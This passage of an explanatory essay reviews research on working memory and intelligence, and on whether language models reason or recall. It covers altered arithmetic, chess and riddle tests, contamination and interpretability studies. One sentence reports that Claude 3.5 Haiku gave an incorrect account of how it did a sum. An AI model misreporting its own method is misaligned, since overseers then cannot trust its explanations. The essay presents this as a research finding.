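Even a correlation of 1 wouldn't show that intelligence is memory in the ordinary sense, because working memory tests measure much more than storage. Repeating a list of digits backwards takes more mental work than repeating it forwards, and Hagemann and colleagues cite a finding that the backward version is almost twice as closely related to intelligence. They also describe a study in which adding tests of simple storage to working memory tests didn't improve the prediction of fluid intelligence. These findings suggest that people differ in intelligence largely because of how well they control and transform the information they are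 holding, which is computation as well as memory in the narrow conception's terms.

The line between storing and processing isn't sharp, though. In *On the Division of Short-Term and Working Memory*, Unsworth and Engle reviewed studies of both kinds of test and concluded that the tests largely measure the same basic processes. Even repeating a long list forwards may take some control, since the person has to keep later items from displacing earlier ones.

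### Loading working memory

A correlation can't show whether a larger working memory makes people reason better. Both might depend on something else, and part of the correlation could come from some people trying harder on every test. To find out, Hagemann and colleagues reduced the working memory available to people while they reasoned.

Sixty students worked on puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of figures with one missing, and the person works out the pattern to choose the missing figure from eight options. A metronome beat once a second throughout. One group said a random digit aloud on every beat, which takes constant attention because people have to avoid falling into a pattern. A second group counted from one to four over and over, a third pressed four keys in a circle, and a fourth only had to ignore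 the metronome.

Only the students who made up random digits solved fewer puzzles, and this difference accounted for 15% of the variation in scores. Because students were assigned to the groups at random, the result is good evidence that taking up people's attention makes them reason worse. Reciting familiar digits and pressing keys did not measurably lower scores, so storing sounds and positions seems to matter less than the general ability to direct attention.

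The random digits may have left most of the students' working memory free, so Hagemann and colleagues gave the same four tasks to a second group of 60 students, who took three working memory tests instead of the matrices. In one test, students saw letters such as A, L and C, then moved each one along the alphabet, giving B, M and D. The four conditions accounted for 36%, 48% and 32% of the variation in the three tests, or about 40% on average. If working memory and fluid intelligence were the same thing, the load should have lowered scores on both kinds of test about equally.

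The difference between the effects on matrices and memory is smaller than the figures of 15% and 40% suggest. The 15% comes from comparing the random-digit group with everyone else, while the 40% also includes the harm that counting and pressing keys did to some of the memory tests. The same comparison on those memory tests gives 30%, 23% and 17%. The matrices scores were also less reliable than the memory scores, which makes any effect on them look smaller. A direct statistical comparison of the two experiments still found a larger effect on memory, though not by a wide margin.

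The experiment shows that working memory contributes to reasoning and makes it unlikely that the two are identical, but it can't show how much of the difference between people comes from working memory. How much variation a load explains depends on how heavy the load is and how much the students differ to begin with, so these figures don't mean that working memory makes up 15% of intelligence.

### Training that didn't transfer

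If a larger working memory makes people reason better, enlarging it should raise their scores on intelligence tests. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported such a rise. They trained people for 8 to 19 days on the dual n-back, a task in which participants follow two streams of items and watch for any item that matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. The trained people improved more on matrix puzzles than people who had not trained.

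A control group that does nothing is a poor comparison, because people who have trained for weeks may expect to do better and try harder. Hagemann and colleagues describe two later experiments in which some participants practised a different or easier task instead. The people who trained on the n-back improved a lot at it but showed no clear gain in fluid intelligence. In one of the experiments, their scores fell slightly on six of eight fluid intelligence tests after 20 sessions.

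A meta-analysis of 87 studies, which Hagemann and colleagues also describe, found that the benefit shrinks quickly as tests become less like the training. Compared with people who had practised something else, trained people gained about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks nearly identical to those they had practised. A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary and equals 15 points on the IQ scale, so this gain is comparable in size to 12 IQ points. The gain was about 0.3 standard deviations on other working memory tasks, and averaged less than 0.1 on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading and arithmetic.

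This is strong evidence that buying a brain-training program won't make someone more intelligent, but it does little to show that working memory doesn't matter for intelligence. A fair test would have to enlarge people's working memory first, and the small gains on unpractised memory tasks suggest that the training hardly did so. People may mostly have learned ways of doing the task they practised, as S.F. did with his digits.

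### Puzzles that need more rules

Some matrix puzzles require people to keep track of more rules than others. In the easiest, a person may only need to notice that the first two figures in a row add up to the third. A harder puzzle might have separate rules for each figure's shape, shading and angle. If working memory helps by letting people hold several rules at once, we might expect it to matter more on the harder puzzles.

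In 2019 Alexander Burgoyne and two colleagues tested 256 students to see whether success on puzzles with more rules is more closely related to working memory. Those puzzles were harder, but the relationship was no stronger. In *Past reflections, present insights*, Đokić, Koso-Drljević and Bilalić (2025) reviewed the earlier studies, most of which had found the same, and then tested 543 people. They couldn't confirm the prediction either.

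Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021), in *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands cannot be used to test*, the role of working memory, argue that the prediction was wrong from the start. They assumed that people usually solve a puzzle if their capacity exceeds the number of rules it needs, and usually fail if it doesn't. Their formula for the chance of success is

P = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))),

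where θ is the person's ability, β is the number of rules, α sets how sharply success rises with ability, and γ is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 1/8 with eight options.

If two people have abilities of 2.5 and 3.5, and α is 2, their chances of solving a one-rule puzzle are 96% and 99%, so the puzzle hardly distinguishes them. With three rules, their chances are 36% and 76%. With five rules, their chances fall to 13% and 17%, and the puzzle again hardly distinguishes them. Working memory matters most for puzzles that are moderately difficult for the people taking the test.

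The correlation can therefore rise, fall or stay level as puzzles get harder, depending on who is taking the test. Frischkorn and Oberauer simulated 12,000 experiments under each of three theories of working memory, including one in which it consists of separate slots and one in which it is a resource that people divide among the rules. None of the theories implied that the correlation must rise. The results from real people fit the view that working memory causes differences in reasoning, but they don't confirm it, because almost any result would have fit.

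If working memory isn't the whole of fluid intelligence, the rest may be the ability to build and maintain temporary links between pieces of information, as Hagemann and colleagues suggest. Solving a matrix puzzle seems to require this, since the person has to connect a change in one row with a similar change in another. But KA did better than most people on matrix reasoning, even though Jonin and colleagues found that he could remember coloured shapes for a few seconds but not which colour went with which shape when the two appeared separately. Perhaps he managed because the figures in a matrix stay in view, or perhaps reasoning uses a different kind of link. One patient's results aren't enough to choose between these explanations. Under either one, the part of fluid intelligence beyond working memory would still be something done to information, which fits the broad sense of computation.

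### A man who couldn't choose a restaurant

Tests of reasoning and memory leave out much of what people need to run their lives. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, a successful accountant who had a brain tumour removed at 35. The operation damaged the lower and middle part of his frontal lobes. He still scored well above average on intelligence and memory tests, and he could talk sensibly about politics, money and moral dilemmas.

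His practical decisions were disastrous. He went into business with a man his family had warned him about, and lost his savings. He lost several jobs, and two marriages ended in divorce. He also struggled with small decisions. Choosing where to eat could take hours. He would compare the menus, seating and atmosphere of several restaurants, drive to each to see how busy it was, and still be unable to choose.

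EVR still knew how people should behave. In later tests he could think of several ways to deal with an awkward social situation and predict what would follow from each. He could search through the options, but he couldn't settle on one.

Damasio explained this with his somatic marker hypothesis. He argued that when people consider an option that turned out badly before, they have a bodily reaction, such as a tightening in the stomach, that steers them away from it before they have thought it through. The damaged part of EVR's brain normally connects situations with these reactions, and without them every restaurant seemed about as good as any other.

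Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game. Players choose cards from four decks without knowing what is in them. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry $1,250 in penalties for every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card and carry $250 in penalties for every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks and began to sweat slightly before choosing from the bad ones, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with them. Patients with damage like EVR's kept choosing from the bad decks and did not sweat beforehand.

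Later experiments weakened this explanation. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more closely in 2004 and found that most of those who chose well already knew which decks were better, so they didn't need an unconscious signal from the body. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks look best at first, because the large penalties come later, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When they rearranged the cards in 2005 to remove this early advantage, patients with similar brain damage chose as well as healthy people. People with a disease that blunts bodily reactions such as sweating also play the game normally. Damasio can reply that the brain may simulate a bodily reaction without producing one, but this makes his hypothesis much harder to test.

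The criticisms concern why EVR decided badly, and they don't dispute that he did. There is some doubt, though, about how much of his intelligence he had kept. In 1995 John Duncan and colleagues tested three other patients with frontal lobe damage. The patients scored high on a standard IQ test, which draws heavily on learned knowledge, but more than 20 points lower on a test of fluid intelligence. A person can therefore have a high IQ after brain damage and still have lost reasoning ability, although it is doubtful that such a loss would explain why someone spends hours choosing a restaurant.

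A defender of the narrow conception could say that EVR had lost a computation that gives each option a value and stops the comparison when further thought isn't worth the time. That may well be correct, and engineers can write such a procedure for a machine. But his test scores showed little sign of the loss, because in a test someone else has already decided which problem to work on, what counts as a good answer and when to stop.

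## Do language models reason, or do they retrieve and match patterns?

A test can also mislead when the test taker has already seen the answers. Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, which includes many of the questions researchers later use to test them, often with worked solutions.

### The same sum in base 9

To separate memorisation from generalisation, researchers change a familiar problem so that a stored answer fails but the method still works, then measure how far the score drops. For example, 35 + 46 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic, and someone who has only memorised sums will give the same answer in base 9. Someone who understands carrying can adapt by carrying at nine instead of ten. In the right-hand column, 5 + 6 makes eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so they write 2 and carry 1. The left-hand column then makes 8, and the answer is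 82.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks in both familiar and changed forms. For example, they changed the number base in arithmetic. In chess, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether a series of opening moves was legal. They also asked easy questions to check that the models had understood the change, such as which number comes after 28 in base 9 (30). The models almost always did worse on the changed tasks, and in arithmetic some fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero accuracy. They still did better than chance on most of the changed tasks.

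How commonly a base is used seemed to matter more than how close it is to base 10. All the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10 in most bases but didn't close it.

It is tempting to conclude from a drop like this that the model has no general method. But suppose a model scores 90% on familiar problems and 60% on altered ones. If stored answers always fail on the altered problems, something else must be producing the 60%. If that method works equally well on the familiar problems, the model needs to recall only three-quarters of the familiar answers to reach 90%, because

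0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9.

So the drop shows that the model relies partly on recall, while the score on the altered problems is a better guide to how good its method is. But that score may be too low if the altered problems are harder, and too high if the model can guess or has met similar alterations in training. Wu and colleagues say that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They found that GPT-4 did best in the changed conditions on the same kinds of problem it did best on normally, which suggests that some of its skill carries over.

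### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the same idea to GSM8K, a popular collection of primary-school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was higher than the typical score on the new versions, as we would expect if some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, but the drop was negligible for GPT-4o.

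The models had more trouble with irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding details like this lowered the accuracy of every model tested, in one case by more than 65%.

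Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. Mistakenly subtracting the five kiwis does look like a habit, since most numbers in school problems are needed for the answer. A child with the same habit might also subtract five, but the researchers didn't test any children.

"Pattern matching" can also mean two things. A model might find a stored problem with nearly the same wording, or it might recognise that a problem requires adding three daily amounts, and then add numbers it has never seen together. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that models can match abstract steps in this second way, but they don't count it as formal reasoning. It is still generalisation, and it resembles Simon's account of intuition, in which a cue calls up a response. The kiwi problem shows that the wrong cue can call up the wrong step, and that the model may not detect the error.

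### A river nobody could cross

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple made the stronger claim that reasoning models face a fundamental limit on their reasoning. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers tested them on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models failed completely on puzzles above a certain size. They also tended to write less about the largest puzzles than about medium-sized ones, which the researchers took as a sign of the limit.

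*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply, argued that the models had run out of space to write their answers. A Tower of Hanoi with N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. At the reply's estimate of about ten tokens, or word pieces, per move, ten discs take 1,023 moves and about 10,000 tokens. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves and about 330,000 tokens, far more than the models could write in one answer. The reply's first version needed correcting because it gave five tokens per move in the text but used ten in the formulas.

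In another of the puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across under these rules. Shojaee and colleagues kept the boat at three even when they used more than five pairs, so they counted the models as failing at puzzles that had no solution.

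These criticisms explain part of the collapse, but they don't fully explain why the models wrote less on the larger puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues report that this happened well below the output limits. A model might stop early because it predicts that the whole list won't fit, or because it can no longer track the state of the puzzle.

A long list of moves is a poor test of reasoning. The general method for the Tower of Hanoi is short: move everything except the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest disc, then move the rest on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. Someone who understood this could easily make a mistake while writing out 1,023 moves by hand.

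### Fifteen hundred chess positions

Chess allows a cleaner test, because the rules are the same in every position and anyone can look up how often a position has occurred. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) collected 500 common, 500 unusual and 500 random positions. Each common position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. They produced the unusual positions by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the start of a game, and discarded any that were in the database. They produced the random positions by scattering the kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board.

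The models received each position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row, and had to reply with a move and a short explanation. With reasoning at its lowest setting, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed illegal moves in 2.2% of common positions, 17.0% of unusual ones and 72.0% of random ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made fewer illegal moves, but its rate also rose, from 0.2% to 8.2% to 51.6%.

Pleiss and colleagues measured the quality of the moves with the chess engine Stockfish, which estimated how much each move worsened the player's position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, the maximum. The table gives the average loss per move. Its whole numbers are calculated from averages and percentage changes in the paper.

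| Player | Common | Unusual | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning setting | 34.8 | 434.1 | 829.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 14.0 | 207.2 | 728.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 11.72 | 72 | 298.81 |
| Leela Chess Zero, two seconds per move | 3.91 | 18 | 53.73 |

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence. A strange position may be harder to play well, but the rules don't get any harder. Someone who has fully learned the rules should slow down in a strange position but not break them more often.

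This is a good argument, but the random positions are harder in one respect. The player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the common positions. A player in check must deal with the threat immediately, so most otherwise legal moves are illegal. In one example, GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning moved a knight, though the king was under attack. Depending on the model, positions with a check accounted for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on random boards.

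Checks don't account for the whole increase. When Pleiss and colleagues left them out, GPT-4o still made illegal moves in 51.7% of random positions, up from 32.7% of unusual ones. The researchers had capped Claude's replies at 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 replies to random positions reached the cap because it had started reasoning instead of just giving a move. Without those replies, its rate of illegal moves falls from 72.0% to 54.3%. The positions where it wrote at length were probably not typical, so neither figure shows how it would have done with a higher cap, but even 54.3% is far above 2.2%.

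### Does reasoning amplify memorisation?

GPT-5 played much better when it could reason at moderate length. It made illegal moves in about 12% of the random positions, nearly always when it was in check, and none in the unusual positions. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chains of thought act mainly as "amplifiers of memorization".

They have two main reasons. First, with minimal reasoning, GPT-5's loss was about 16 times as high on random positions as on common ones, and with moderate reasoning it was about 25 times as high. Second, each additional 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by 22.5% on common positions, but by only 7.2% on unusual ones and 3.8% on random ones.

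The ratio in the first comparison grew only because GPT-5's average loss on common positions, which the ratio divides by, was very small with reasoning. The table shows that reasoning lowered the average loss by about 40 centipawns on common positions, 420 on unusual ones and 547 on random ones. The gap between common and random positions shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287.

The second comparison has a similar problem. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a typical common position and 17,000 on a random one. Reasoning gained about 12 centipawns per 1,000 tokens on common positions, 36 on unusual ones and 32 on random ones, which reverses the order given by percentages. Both measures are reasonable, but a conclusion about what reasoning does shouldn't depend on which one we choose.

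The percentage reductions aren't very clear evidence for memorisation either. The largest, 85%, was on the unusual positions, which don't appear in the database, compared with 77% on the common positions and 65% on the random ones. If reasoning mostly helped the model to use stored positions, the largest reduction should have been on the common ones. Pleiss and colleagues could reply that the unusual positions still resemble ordinary openings, so general knowledge of openings helps. That is true, but applying that knowledge to a position nobody has played is generalisation.

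The loss of Leela, a specialised engine, was about 14 times as high on random positions as on common ones, close to GPT-5's 16 times with minimal reasoning. Leela also learned mostly from normal games, so we can't tell from this whether the random positions are harder or only less familiar. But it shows that a player can have a large ratio and still play legal moves in every position and good moves in nearly all of them.

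The study also finds that progress is slowing on unfamiliar positions. On random boards, GPT-4o's average loss was 9% lower than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-5's was 6% lower than GPT-4o's. But the 6% figure is for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and moderate reasoning lowered its loss by 65%. With that reasoning included, GPT-5 improved more on its predecessor than GPT-4o did.

There is strong evidence that familiarity matters, but little support for amplified memorisation. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning still lost the equivalent of a knight or bishop per move on random boards, and it made an illegal move in about 22% of the random positions where it was in check. A careful beginner could avoid that mistake by looking at which pieces attack the king.

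### Riddles without the trick

Pleiss and colleagues didn't test people on their positions, but Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues gave people and models the same problems in *The Riddle Riddle* (2026). They collected 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original riddle, a horse on a 5-metre rope reaches food 15 metres away because the other end of the rope isn't tied to anything. In the altered version, the rope is tied to a post but the food is 3 metres away, so the horse can walk to it.

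Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. A hundred people answered six questions each, three of each kind.

| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

On the altered riddles, 91% of the models' mistakes came from answering as if there were a trick when there was none. People tended instead to miss real tricks. Across both kinds of question, the models scored 68% and the people 66%.

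Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles, by giving them the first 40% of the words and asking for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models tended to do better on riddles they remembered well, but worse on altered versions of those riddles. A stored answer can therefore displace a correct answer that the model might otherwise have found, so the score on altered riddles probably understates what the models can work out.

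But Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still got 86% of the altered versions right, slightly better than people did, so memorising a riddle doesn't force a model to repeat the original answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that had memorised far fewer riddles, also did much better than Claude Opus 4.6 on the altered versions. Language models therefore differ in how prone they are to this failure.

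The comparison with people isn't quite even. Each model saw every question separately, while people saw six in a row, half of them without a trick, and could learn from the first few that some questions were straightforward. People also had no time limit, whereas the models had to give an answer with a one-sentence explanation, and Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used extended reasoning. The results show how the models answer without checking, which matters because many people use them that way, but not what they can do when they check.

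### Had the models seen the exam?

Altered problems matter partly because the originals may be in the training data, which researchers call contamination. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and, for 13.8% of them, found substantial parts of the wording and the correct answer.

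We can work out how much this could raise a score. If a model would get 70% of the leaked questions right anyway, memorising all of them would add at most

0.138 × 0.30 ≈ 0.04,

or about four percentage points. That is enough to change the order of two models on a leaderboard, but not enough to explain how a model gets most of the test right. A web search will miss some leaks, though, so the true share may be higher. Reddy and Karmakar also estimate a gain of four points, but their figure comes from multiplying the accuracy by the share of leaked questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4. It doesn't measure what any model gained.

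They also had GPT-4o reword 100 questions and gave them to six models. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the new wording described the main people or things in a question without naming them. Some of this drop may come from having to identify them first. For example, a question about "the emperor who lost at Waterloo" requires the reader to identify Napoleon before answering, which some people would fail to do too.

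The results also vary in ways that contamination doesn't easily explain. Two models lost 14.6 points, but GPT-4o lost nothing. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got only 29.2% of the original questions right. Guessing among four options would get about 25%, so something probably went wrong in collecting or marking its answers. The paper also reports an average drop of 7.0 points, but its breakdown by subject gives 11.5 for the same questions and models.

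The paper reports signs of memorisation in 72.5% of the questions. The researchers hid a word in the question or one of the wrong answers and asked the model to fill it in. They compared the results with random guessing, but a missing word is often easy to guess from the rest of the sentence. Someone who has never seen a biology exam can complete "the mitochondrion is the powerhouse of the ____". Without a comparison with new questions of the same kind, we can't infer much from the figure about how much the models have memorised.

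Models don't always do much worse when researchers change test problems suspected of having leaked into the training data. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, made small changes to the inputs of 19 programming tests and measured how sharply the output of eight models worsened. Defects4J and CVEFixes, which many researchers suspect have leaked, were among the tests where output worsened less. This suggests that the models weren't relying on exact copies, though a model that does badly on the original problems can't get much worse. Djiré and colleagues note that a large drop may come from either memorisation or not knowing enough to solve the changed problem.

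### Holding people to the same standard

Most people also do worse on unfamiliar problems, so a drop in performance on them doesn't prove an inability to reason. The clearest evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, B, 3 and 2, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they have to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 2, because only those cards could break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 3.

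In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version in which the cards stood for people in a bar and the rule was that anyone drinking beer had to be over 19. Almost three-quarters correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. None of them solved the version with letters and numbers, although its logic is the same. The usual conclusion is that people reason better about familiar things, not that the students solved the bar version without reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that language models similarly made more logical mistakes when they had to reason from false statements.

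Chess masters' memory for a board also gets much worse when the pieces are placed randomly, but they don't forget the rules. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which both experts and novices spotted double checks with an error rate below 1%, even when letters replaced the usual symbols for the pieces. Those people were looking at a board, while the models had to reconstruct one from a line of text. A better comparison would be with people given the same text and no board or paper.

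Someone who knows that a problem is unfamiliar can slow down, draw a diagram and check each step. Wu and colleagues suggest that people can cope with most of the changed tasks in their study if they have enough time, though they didn't test this. Models at their lowest reasoning setting have little chance to slow down, so the fairest comparison is between people with plenty of time and models with full reasoning.

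None of these studies makes that comparison with the newest models. Pleiss and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning only for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and only up to a moderate level. Fascendini and colleagues tested models from 2026 but without extended reasoning. GPT-5's results suggest that more reasoning would shrink the drop considerably, though some of the drop might remain on the strangest problems. Newer models may do better still. Pleiss and colleagues cite scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, when it came out in March 2026. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had recorded a score above 60%.

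A good next experiment would compare common chess positions with rare ones that can occur in real games and have the same number of pieces and checks. It would show each position both as text and as a picture to people and the newest models, with no time limit. If the models still broke the rules more often in the rare positions and the people didn't, that would be much stronger evidence that the models hadn't fully learned the rules.

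## What do trained networks compute inside?

A score measures how often a model is right, but not how it reaches its answers. Suppose a model correctly calculates that 226 − 68 = 158. It may have stored the answer to that problem, as a lookup table would. It may combine rough heuristics, such as that the answer is between 150 and 160 and ends in 8. Or it may use a general procedure, such as subtracting column by column. Researchers can find evidence for one of these explanations by changing the problem and checking whether the score drops, but a large enough collection of heuristics would pass most such tests.

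Researchers can settle more by looking inside the network. They can record the output of every unit, called its activation, during a forward pass, then change some activations and run the rest of the network again. If the answer changes as a proposed explanation predicts, the result supports that explanation. Lin and colleagues used this method to trace a chess network's moves, and other researchers have used it to study arithmetic, simple inference and rhyme.

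### Adding on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer goes from storing answers to computing them. Its task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). They used a 113-hour clock, which gives 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and trained the transformer on 30% of these pairs.

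The network soon got every training sum right but nearly all other sums wrong, as a pure memoriser would. After thousands more rounds of training, it fairly suddenly began to get the other sums right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The group read the procedure off the trained weights. The network turns each number into an angle, like the position of an hour hand. On a 12-hour clock each hour takes up 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles A and B using the identities

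cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

For 9 + 5, the cosine of the combined angle is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network doesn't need to subtract 12, because 420° and 60° have the same cosine and sine.

It then gives each possible answer, with angle C, a score of cos(A + B − C), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the rest. On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring hours are about 3° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would still score 0.998. To separate such close answers, the network uses five hands that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer gets the full score from all five.

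When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, whereas removing all the others slightly improved its performance. They also found that the network had changed gradually, even though its improvement was sudden. It first memorised the training sums, then built the trigonometric procedure while the stored answers were still in place, and finally lost the stored answers. Training penalised large weights, which favours one compact procedure over thousands of separately stored answers.

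The network's weights implement these identities, though nobody supplied them, and they work for sums that were not in its training data. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that modest changes to a network's design can lead it to learn a different procedure for the same sums, or several in parallel.

### A bag of heuristics

Nanda's network did only modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how general-purpose language models do ordinary arithmetic. They found many units that each respond to a simple property of the problem or its answer, rather than a table of stored sums or a single procedure. They called this collection a bag of heuristics.

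One such unit responds when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, that leaves 31 candidates. A unit that favours answers ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and a unit with a different range could distinguish between them. No single unit is reliable, but together they usually pick out the right number. Switching off the units for a particular heuristic reduced accuracy more on problems where that heuristic applied.

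*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) reports a similar finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, which published the paper. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. A model can therefore describe its own method incorrectly even when its answer is correct.

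Clock arithmetic and heuristics may also work together. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models with six to eight billion weights represent numbers partly as angles and use the angles to add. An angle that makes one full turn every ten numbers gives the last digit, so it could supply the digit that one of the paths in Claude uses.

Arithmetic in language models also seems to depend on fairly specialised parts of the network. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ranked components of a model's weights by how sharply small changes to them alter the model's error, and removed those with the least general effect. The edited models were consistently worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but they could still reason logically and answer factual questions when the answer was in the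 text they were given. So in these models arithmetic has more in common with remembering facts than with general reasoning.

### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers traced the features behind its answer, Austin, and found two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento, a change that a stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain.

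The model also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so recall and inference both contributed to the answer. Both steps of the inference are themselves acts of memory, because the model retrieves Texas from Dallas and then uses Texas as the cue for retrieving Austin. This reasoning is modest, but it lets a model answer questions about pairs of facts that nobody has put together in writing.

In another example, the model had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote any of that line, which came out as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", and when they added features for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green". Training a model to predict the next piece of text can therefore produce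 one that plans several words ahead, although a line of verse is a short distance.

A later paper, *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), studied longer inferences, in which Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models apply a series of rules to a set of facts. It focused on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Some heads carry information about a rule, its condition or a fact to heads in deeper layers, which select the rule and premise to use next. This resembles the cycle of a rule-based program like MYCIN, but the jobs are much less clearly separated, since many heads do several of them at once.

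*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) tested whether recall and reasoning use the same components. Disabling one set of components lowered the accuracy of factual recall by up to 15% and left reasoning intact, while disabling another set similarly impaired multi-step reasoning. As with amnesic patients, this suggests that recall and reasoning are at least partly separate. But even a 15% loss leaves most of the ability in place, so the disabled components can't account for all of either ability.

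### 81 steps and 59,049 routes

A model that can chain familiar steps may be able to solve problems it has never seen. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) develop this idea into a theory in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. They argue that pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning are ends of one spectrum. In step-by-step reasoning, each new piece of text depends only on a few recent pieces. In pattern recognition, it depends on a long stretch of earlier text, all of which the model has to match against patterns it has learned.

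Imagine a kind of problem that takes ten stages, with three possible states at each stage. Any state can lead to any of the three at the next stage, so there are nine possible steps between one stage and the next, and 9 × 9 = 81 in all. The number of complete routes is

3¹⁰ = 59,049.

A learner who knows the 81 steps can follow every one of these routes if the right next step depends only on the current state. If the right step depends on the whole route so far, the learner also needs experience of a great many routes.

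Nadgir and colleagues prove a limit on how many examples it takes to see the steps. They count a route as covered once each of its steps has appeared in at least one example. If |E| is the number of steps and ε is the share of routes that may remain uncovered, the average number of random examples needed is at most

|E| / ε = 81 / 0.05 = 1,620

to cover 95% of the routes. That is less than 3% of all the routes, and the bound is generous. Every example shows nine steps at once, so here about 45 random examples would already leave fewer than 5% of the routes uncovered on average.

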